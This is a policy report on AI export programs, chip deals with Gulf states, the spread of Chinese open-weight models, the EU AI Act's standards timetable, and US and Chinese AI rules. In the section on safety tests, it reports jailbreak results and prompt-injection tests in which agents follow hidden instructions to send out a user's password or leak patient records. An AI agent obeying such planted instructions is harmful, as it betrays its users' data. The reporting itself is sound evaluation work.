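The department also wants American content to make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value. It counts only value added by manufacturing in the United States, so a consortium may struggle to reach this with accelerators from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Officials can approve a package that falls short, but applying the rule strictly could exclude much of the hardware they most want to export.

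### Thirty-three offers

Companies submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department approved the first 33 on 16 November 2026. By then Trump had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the program is now called the American SI Exports Program.

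One of the 33 packages comes from the business-software company Salesforce. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that it runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and combines the company's models with those of other developers. Each package still needs a buyer, and American diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu". Approved consortia get faster reviews of their export licences and priority for federal financing, but the government promises them neither a licence nor a loan.

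Since 30 November, companies have also been able to seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers. This suits customers better, because a ministry that already has a data centre may only want a model and an application. It also weakens the original idea of selling the whole system.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that officials might approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The selection rules make this a real danger because applicants choose their own target countries and the department uses no fixed scoring system. The department favours markets where American support could determine whether an American or a Chinese supplier wins, but it can approve a package for any market.

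Much of the money would come from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods. It can lend to the buyer, or guarantee a commercial loan and repay the lender if the buyer defaults. EXIM (2026) announced a special scheme for AI exports in May. The bank will now count some foreign parts when it works out how much to finance. In EXIM's example, this increases its support by more than $80 million, or about a third.

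The bank may have up to $135 billion of loans outstanding and was using about $34.1 billion of that, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. At Huang's price of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, the remaining $101 billion would pay for about two large data centres. The bank also needs reasonable assurance that borrowers will repay, so poor countries, to which a free Chinese model may appeal most, could find it hardest to get a loan.

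### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf states have the money and energy for large data centres, and have had the most success in obtaining American chips. In May 2025 Trump and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms allowed up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised much smaller exports, the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

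Qatar reached its own agreement a year later. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promises to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, they would need about half a gigawatt of power. The announcement doesn't specify which chips Qatar will get, which matters because a B200 has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100.

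Only 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. American companies will operate the other 200,000 in data centres in Qatar, so two thirds of the computing power will stay with companies that American officials can regulate directly. Qatar must also accept rules on who may enter the buildings, who may use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers. BIS will monitor compliance.

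In its November rule on rented chips, BIS also warned all host countries that if a government tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from that country or require new licences for its chips. A host could therefore lose supplies because of what private companies do on its territory.

American officials pressed the Emirati company G42 to give up Chinese hardware, and they had leverage because G42 needed American chips. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. This leverage did not extend to Chinese models with open weights, which can be downloaded without a supplier's approval. K2-Think, an Emirati model, builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

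### Who can use the best American models?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It sold Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5 mostly to organisations it had vetted, according to the German broadcaster DW. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, fearing that users could bypass the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationalities immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call the order the first time the United States had applied export controls to a deployed model.

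Access returned in stages. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version of Mythos throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American companies again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The EU did not get Mythos until September (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

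Foreign customers can usually buy the models that American companies sell to the public, but they need the developer's approval for the most sensitive ones, and the US government may intervene. Such intervention has affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the day some American companies regained access to Mythos. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

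Companies also set their own limits on who can use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model, didn't allow companies based in the EU to use it directly, though Europeans could use other companies' products that contained it. Meta had earlier complained that European rules were unpredictable.

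Competitors quickly took advantage of the June order. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could use it. Japan's Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" for its own model. Training a model takes much longer than a day, so the order gave these companies a better sales argument for products they had already built, although Graylin and Rosenwasser see such releases as responses to it. The order will have changed the market only if customers switch, which takes time.

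### How widely do people use Chinese models?

Chinese open-weight models had been gaining users long before June. Three common measures show this, but none counts a model's users.

Researchers from MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers with 15.8 per cent. In January 2026 Chinese state media reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads there. Downloads do not measure how much a model is used, because an automated testing system can download the same file every day without anybody using it, while a bank might serve a million customers with a model it downloaded once.

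A company can train an existing model further on its own documents or language for a small fraction of the original cost. The number of these derived models shows which models developers choose to build on. Stanford researchers found that 63 per cent of the new derived models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Many derived models are experiments with hardly any users, but some are important. Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, as does one that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published in June 2026.

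Paid use is better evidence of demand. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, measures traffic in tokens. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026. However, OpenRouter's data omit most large customers, which buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company, and models that companies run on their own machines. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service, which outsiders could not have learned from OpenRouter.

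Token counts are also a poor measure of income. If customers paid five times as much for a token from an American model as for one from a Chinese model, then for every 100 tokens they would spend 61 units on the Chinese models and 195 on the others. Chinese models would account for 61 per cent of tokens but only 24 per cent of spending. Chinese models are clearly popular among developers who compare prices, but these figures don't show that most of the world's businesses have chosen them.

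Foster compares open release to outsourcing. The developer builds the general model and leaves other firms to adapt it for their own industries, which helps the developer win a market without building every product itself. Those firms may learn enough to become competitors, though Foster expects leading developers to keep much of their power. Open release also helps a Chinese company that is short of accelerators. If a bank in Jakarta runs Qwen on its own machines, for example, Alibaba doesn't need any chips to serve it.

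Alibaba also earns nothing directly from that bank, which gives it a reason to keep its best models closed, as it did with Qwen3-Max in September 2025. The Chinese government supports open release in AI Plus, so a general ban on open release would reverse its own policy, but it has a legal tool to impose one. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok, and it could add model weights to the same list. A ban would stop new versions from reaching foreigners, but they would keep the copies they already have.

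### Safety tests and copied answers

American officials warn foreign buyers that Chinese models are less safe. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published tests comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones. It downloaded the DeepSeek weights and ran them on its own machines. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

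CAISI also tested agents by hiding hostile instructions in the material they worked on. An agent reading email might find a message telling it to send out the user's password. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. Compared with the American models, DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many Chinese government narratives that CAISI considered misleading.

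The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, so it has a stake in these results. Chinese developers have also since released much newer models. But anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and repeat the tests, which is much harder with a closed model whose developer can change it at any time. A buyer can also reduce some of the risks by adding filters or restricting what an agent may do.

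The other American complaint is about distillation, or training on a rival model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this, through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too few to replace ordinary training data, but the copied answers could still have been valuable, because developers use small sets of very good examples late in training to teach skills such as writing code.

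Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers, so it could sue for breach of contract. A copyright claim would be harder, since American law generally protects only works with a human author. Anthropic would also have to enforce a judgment against companies in China. Critics see some hypocrisy in the complaint, because American developers also saved money by training their models on other people's books without asking or paying, though the legal issues differ.

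The dispute over distillation could affect adoption in two ways. If Chinese developers rely heavily on answers from American models, stricter account checks might slow their next models. And if the US government punished companies that use distilled models, a foreign bank might avoid Qwen to protect its business in America, though it would otherwise have little reason to care how Qwen was trained.

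### Europe's customers and its best-known developer

The European Commission presented its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025. The Commission wants organisations to consider AI whenever they make an important decision, and it encourages public bodies to prefer European and open-source products. It also turned existing advice centres for small businesses into places where those businesses can learn about AI. The strategy draws on about €1 billion from existing EU programmes. Spread over the EU's roughly 1.5 million businesses with at least ten employees, that is about €650 each, so the money can pay for advice and examples but not for most companies' software.

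Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of the EU businesses it surveyed used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The share was 55 per cent among large companies and 17 per cent among small ones. In Denmark it was 42 per cent, and in Romania about 5 per cent. Eurostat counts a company as a user if it has adopted at least one AI technology, and doesn't publish whose models companies use. A campaign to raise adoption could succeed and still increase Europe's dependence on American suppliers.

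Mistral is Europe's best hope of avoiding this. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, of which the chip-equipment company ASML contributed €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11 per cent. ASML's contribution was more than the Commission found for its whole adoption strategy. ASML wanted to use Mistral's models in its machines and research. The deal gave Mistral a European main shareholder, while many European start-ups depend on American investors.

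Mistral releases some of its models with open weights and sells others as a service. It trained Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model from December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 more Nvidia chips. Microsoft also sells access to Mistral's models through its cloud. A European customer can therefore avoid American models more easily than American hardware.

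### One ministry, three systems

A health ministry in a country with no large AI developer might want an assistant that answers nurses' questions about treatment and can read patients' notes. It could rent an American model, install a Chinese open-weight model on American chips that it owns, or run an open-weight Mistral model on an American company's cloud.

| Who can ... | American hosted model | Chinese model on the ministry's own American chips | European model on an American cloud |
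|---|---|---|---|
| switch it off? | The developer, its cloud provider or the US government | Only the ministry; the US government can block replacement chips | The cloud company or the US government |
| read the data? | The provider, and American authorities with a warrant | The ministry, and anyone who breaks in | The cloud company, and American authorities with a warrant |
| raise the price? | The developer | Chip sellers, when the machines need replacing | The cloud company |
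| shape the answers? | The developer, at every update | The Chinese developer before release, the ministry afterwards | Mistral before release, the ministry afterwards |

The American model probably gives the nurses the best answers and needs the fewest engineers, but it also leaves the ministry most exposed. In June 2026 a customer in the ministry's position would have lost Fable 5 overnight. The ministry can limit who reads the data by using confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the cloud operator can't read it. CNAS (2026) notes that this can be too expensive for some markets and suggests using export financing to cover part of the extra cost.

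The ministry would risk sending patients' notes to China if its nurses used DeepSeek's own app, which stores users' data there and which Italy's privacy regulator blocked in January 2025. Running the model domestically avoids this risk, because the model itself does not send notes to China, but it doesn't remove the agent problem that CAISI found. If the assistant can send email, a hostile instruction hidden in a document might make it leak a patient's records.

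If the ministry uses the European model, it is most vulnerable through its cloud provider. An American sanction could close its account there, though it could keep a copy of Mistral's weights and install them elsewhere. In the EU, the proposed cloud assurance levels might rule out using such a cloud for patient records.

Price is easier to quantify. Suppose 10,000 nurses each ask 20 questions a day, and each question, with its answer and the patient's notes, takes 3,000 tokens. They would use 600 million tokens a day. At $5 per million tokens, the ministry would pay the American developer about $1.1 million a year.

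If a customer needed four servers at $400,000 each to run an open model, it would spend $320,000 a year on them over five years. Electricity would add about $60,000 a year and a small team of engineers perhaps $500,000, bringing the total to about $880,000. If the American developer doubled its price to $2.2 million a year, switching to the open model would save the customer about $1.3 million a year. Even a difficult switch that cost $2 million would pay for itself in about 18 months. Open models therefore limit what the American developer can charge all its customers, including those who never switch.

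A developer's control over a model's answers lasts longer than its other forms of control. A Chinese developer has to remove sources with too much politically forbidden material from its training data, and a health ministry that adopts the model cannot easily teach it what was left out. This matters little for a question about the dose of an antibiotic, but more for one about the history of an epidemic in China. American and European models also reflect their makers' choices, for example about when to refuse a question on abortion. If the model's weights are open, the ministry can at least test it, train it further on the ministry's own guidelines and be sure that it won't change without notice.

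That takes skill and machines as well as a file. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, express a country's control over its models as a score between 0 and 1:

control over models = 1 − e^(−ax) + θ × data × compute

Here x is spending on models, a is how well the country uses the money, and θ is how much good data and compute strengthen each other. Results are capped at 1. Suppose spending alone gives a score of 0.4, θ is 0.5, and the country scores 0.8 for data but only 0.2 for compute. Its control over models is then 0.48. Raising the compute score to 0.7 would increase control to 0.68. The formula is assumed rather than measured, but it explains why a ministry with excellent records and no servers gains little from a free model. Singh and Sengupta add that control can weaken as a country accepts updates and connects its model to foreign services.

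Adoption therefore gives a supplier control mainly when the supplier also runs the system. American companies have that control over customers of their hosted models, and an American cloud company has much of it even when the model is French. Alibaba and DeepSeek have very little control over a ministry that runs its own copy, however many ministries do so. They do gain influence over how the model answers, and engineers who know their products may choose them again. China would gain much more if its developers designed their models to run best on Huawei's chips and the ministry bought those chips for its next data centre.

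The Washington Examiner's claim that adoption is nearly irreversible is also most plausible for the systems around the model. The nurses' assistant has to connect to patient records, appointment systems and login accounts, and staff have to learn to use it. If one supplier built all those connections in its own format, changing the model would mean rebuilding them. A ministry can avoid much of this by keeping its records in a common format, writing its own test questions, and trying a second model on those questions before it signs the first contract.

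## Whose rules and standards will others follow?

A ministry can write its own test questions for AI models, but it will probably borrow most of its other AI rules from abroad. The EU has one broad law. The United States has voluntary federal tests and a growing number of state laws, while China has several narrower rules that regulators apply before a product reaches the public. Developers care which of these spread because each new set of rules can require more tests and paperwork, or another version of the product.

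### How a standard gains legal force

A law imposes duties and lets an authority punish anyone who ignores them. A technical standard describes in detail how to do something, such as checking a system for bias, and companies can usually choose whether to follow it. A voluntary code is a set of commitments that companies sign. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a CV-sorting program to have a quality management system, but leaves most of the details to a standard.

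The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations of national standards bodies, to write a standard. Their experts draft it and the national bodies vote on it. The Commission then compares the text with the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows this harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities must then prove that the company broke the law. A developer may use another method, but has to show that it works.

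### Who does what under the AI Act

The AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The law imposes detailed duties on high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Chatbots mainly have to make clear that they are machines, and most other systems face no special rules.

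Suppose a Spanish company builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model and sells it to a supermarket chain through a Dutch distributor. OpenAI has to document the model so that the Spanish company understands what it can do. The Spanish company has most of the duties because it is the provider of the finished system. It has to test the tool, keep records and design it so that a person can overrule it. The distributor checks that the paperwork is complete. The supermarket chain has to assign trained staff to supervise the tool and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the chain sold the tool under its own name, it would take on the provider's duties too.

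The EU has stricter rules for the largest models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. 3,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need a little over three months to perform that many operations. The developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

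A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. The Commission can still apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. It may need to do so more often as developers learn to train good models with less compute.

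Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models, so their developers have less legal certainty than the maker of a hiring tool can eventually expect.

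The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office's new enforcement team has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

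### Late standards and the new timetable

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, had two years for work that usually takes three to five, according to a CEN-CENELEC presentation.

The standards committee JTC 21 hoped to save time by adopting or adapting international standards, but many of these deal with risks to the organisation that uses AI, while the EU's AI Act deals with risks to other people. A bank, for example, could manage its own financial and legal risks well while its software wrongly refused people loans. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly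 with the international bodies. Writing its own standards let the committee follow the Act more closely, but took longer.

Critics also object to who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 55 per cent of the 143 committee members it counted in January 2025 came from companies or consultancies. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had questioned the Commission about the experts' backgrounds and the standards bodies' transparency. Companies know how their systems work, so excluding them would make the standards worse, but they also benefit from requirements that are easy to meet.

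In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip a final vote. The first finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gained legal force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping were still unfinished, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerated when it announced that EN 18286 "changes everything".

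In June 2026, EU legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that delayed the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July, six days before those rules would have applied, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
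|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking rules for older content generators |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (previously August 2026) |
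| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (previously August 2027) |

The delay can last longer than the table shows. A company that sells a hiring tool to private employers before December 2027 may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company with a product almost ready therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027.

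Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. The basic duties for high-risk systems largely survived, but legislators weakened the duty to train staff in using AI, moved machinery to separate rules and added a ninth ban. They also gave the AI Office more power over chatbots and other products that developers build on their own models.

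### American tests and state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested DeepSeek's models, works mainly by agreement with companies. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have given its staff access to models to test, for example, whether a model helps someone write malware or build a biological weapon. CAISI also helps industry write voluntary standards, and the Commerce Department has told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

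CAISI cannot fine a developer or stop a release. The Commerce Department used export-control law to issue its June 2026 order to Anthropic. American developers therefore normally face few federal safety rules, but officials can intervene suddenly.

State legislators have filled part of the gap by passing their own AI laws. Trump's officials want to override these laws, arguing that a start-up can't follow 50 sets of rules. Congress has been reluctant to do this without passing a federal law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and by November 2026 New York had begun registering developers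 under its own AI law, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| State law | Starts | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

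California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. It lets each company decide how to manage risk but requires it to publish its plan and follow it. The Illinois audits will go further because an outsider will check compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as the first that any state has required.

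The state penalties are small by European standards. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so the EU could fine it up to $6 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The state laws probably affect a large developer more through publicity and lawsuits than through fines.

### Filing and labelling in China

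China has no single AI law either, but its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has more power over products before they launch. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file a description of how the algorithms work and an assessment of their risks. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have also needed a security assessment and a separate filing.

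The developer tests the model and submits the results to a provincial office, which tries out the service and passes the file to the national regulator. In practice, the company waits for approval. More than 600 services had completed the process by November 2025. A company that builds an app on an approved model completes a simpler local registration.

The tests limit what a chatbot may refuse as well as what it may say. Under a 2024 technical document, testers draw at least 300 items from a list of questions the chatbot should refuse, and it may answer no more than 5 per cent of them. They draw another 300 that it should answer, including questions about Chinese politics and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A developer therefore can't pass by making the chatbot avoid politics.

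China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, 11 months before the EU's transparency rules applied. Developers must add a hidden mark to each file's metadata and, in many cases, a label that people can see or hear. Social media platforms must check for the marks and label the posts. The accompanying national standard is mandatory, unlike the one for checking training data.

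China's cybersecurity standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework lists risks ranging from biased data to loss of human control, along with possible countermeasures. It creates no legal duties, but it gives companies an idea of what later standards may require.

These rules mainly cover services for the public in China. A bank in Jakarta that downloads a Qwen model doesn't have to file anything in Beijing. Other countries can therefore use Chinese models without adopting China's regulatory system.

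### The international committee

American, European and Chinese experts meet in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations. About 40 countries take part, and each has one vote. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. Companies provide much of the American expertise, while China's delegation works more closely with its government. China hosted the committee's first meeting in 2018, and a Chinese expert has led its working group on computing methods.

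The EU has no vote on international standards, but its member states do. If their standards bodies agreed, they could easily outvote the United States and China, though each also answers to its own national industries. The EU can also influence companies through JTC 21, which adopts international standards where they suit the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. This gives experts from any country a reason to draft texts that Europeans can use.

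The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can pay an independent auditor to certify that they follow it, and Anthropic and Microsoft have done so. Certification shows that a company has procedures, but not that its model is safe. Such standards can still become law, because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to use relevant international standards when they write technical regulations. A government with few AI experts may also welcome a text it doesn't have to write itself.

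In the AI Action Plan, the White House accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Chinese participation alone doesn't prove this, since American companies also propose standards that suit their products. A better test is whether the final standard favours equipment that only one country's companies make.

### Does the Brussels effect apply to AI?

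Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through the market. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU law, and will follow it worldwide if that is cheaper than offering two versions of its product. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* gives the EU's privacy law as the classic example. Bradford also described a second route, in which foreign governments copy the rules.

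AI developers have reason to apply only some EU rules worldwide. They won't want to train a large model twice, so EU rules on documenting or testing models should affect customers everywhere. But developers can easily switch a feature on or off by country, or launch it later in Europe. A late launch loses them some sales but keeps the EU rules from affecting customers elsewhere.

#### What companies have changed

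Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-generated text, are some of the clearest evidence for Bradford's argument. Anthropic introduced them to comply with the AI Act and applies them "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). But Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* explains that access to the detector is limited mainly to organisations that qualify under EU law, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. An American teacher may therefore receive marked text but be unable to check it.

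Other changes are harder to attribute to the EU. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI embeds signals that show where content came from, and that Google and Meta have promised similar tools. California had scheduled its own law on marking AI-generated images, video and audio to take effect the same day as the EU's, so the companies had at least two reasons to act.

*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes research on companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures. Nearly half of these companies have no legal duty to follow it. The citations show that managers know the law and think investors or customers will recognise it. They are weaker evidence that the companies have changed their products, because mentioning a law takes almost no effort.

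Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Euronews reported that Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list. All these companies must follow the AI Act if they supply models in the EU, but the code's signatories so far are mainly companies that already worked with European regulators.

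#### What companies have kept out of Europe

Several companies have chosen to delay or restrict their products in the EU. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones there until April 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta's licence for Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expects that some of the most advanced models may arrive in Europe a few weeks late. These cases count against the strongest version of Bradford's claim, since the companies found it worthwhile to treat Europe separately. A delay of a few weeks is weak evidence against the claim, however, if Europe then gets the same model as everyone else.

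#### Laws abroad

Few governments have copied the AI Act closely. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed laws modelled on Europe's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Analysts doubted that Peru could enforce its laws. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024.

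South Korea and Vietnam have since adopted AI laws with special duties for riskier uses. These laws resemble the AI Act more in structure than in strictness. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is very little for a large company. Other governments seem to have borrowed the EU's way of classifying AI without accepting the same regulatory burden.

#### Pressure from Washington and retreat in Brussels

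The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code of practice, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions over the EU's digital rules, and named Mistral as a possible target. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in August 2026 that Washington might treat enforcement of AI rules as another attack on American business.

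These threats change Bradford's calculation. A company may find it cheap to follow a rule worldwide and still ask its government to fight that rule. A country that depends on American trade may also hesitate to copy the EU's rules. But the Commission began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule, so American pressure has not stopped the part of the law that affects leading developers most.

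The delay to the EU's high-risk rules matters more for whether other countries copy them. The Kenyan or Indonesian government can't yet see whether the EU's approach to hiring software works, because most of the standards for it don't exist and companies don't have to comply until December 2027. The Brussels effect is real for inexpensive measures such as watermarks, and perhaps for safety documents, but there is little evidence of it for the more expensive duties.

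### How American or Chinese standards could spread instead

Some American standards already spread without any law requiring them. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to databases and other software. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's cloud business adopted it. Programmers use it because it saves them from writing a separate connection for every model. A health ministry that uses it can change suppliers more easily, so the spread of an American standard doesn't always increase dependence on American companies.

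American safety rules would have a similar influence if foreign governments accepted CAISI's test results in place of their own, or copied the state laws' requirement that developers publish a safety framework. Export packages could spread American tests if buyers wrote them into their contracts. American influence would look weaker if customers in countries buying the packages still asked for proof that a product met EU standards, or if American developers wrote their safety documents mainly to satisfy the AI Office.

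The best evidence that others are following China's rules would be a foreign regulator that required developers to file models before launch and used Chinese tests to review them. Chinese phone makers could also spread their country's labelling format by building it into cameras and apps sold abroad. Membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization is much weaker evidence. Vietnam and Brazil both signed its founding agreement, yet Vietnam's AI law and the bill that Brazil's Senate passed sort systems by risk, as the EU does.

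## Who controls frontier AI?

Control over frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, includes four powers: to set rules for others, to build such models, to deny others the means of building them, and to find substitutes for what others withhold. Different actors often hold these powers. The EU can set terms for models that no European developer has matched. Anthropic can build leading models, but in June 2026 it had to withdraw two of them after an order from the US Commerce Department.

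### What each side can withhold

The table lists the main things each government or its companies could refuse to supply. The replacement times are rough estimates based on past cases, such as Japan's fifteen-year effort to rely less on Chinese rare earths.

| Holder | What it can withhold | Time others need to replace it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia accelerators | Many years at the same volume | The government, through export licences |
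| United States | The best closed models | Days to switch to a weaker model, months to match the best | Usually the developer, but the government can intervene |
| EU | ASML's EUV machines | Many years | The Dutch government |
| EU | Permission to sell AI in its market | No equivalent market, though a developer can do without it | The Commission and national authorities |
| China | Gallium | About three years | The government |
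| China | Heavy rare earths | Five years or more | The government |
| China | New open-weight models | Months; copies already downloaded keep working | Usually the developer, but the government could impose a ban |

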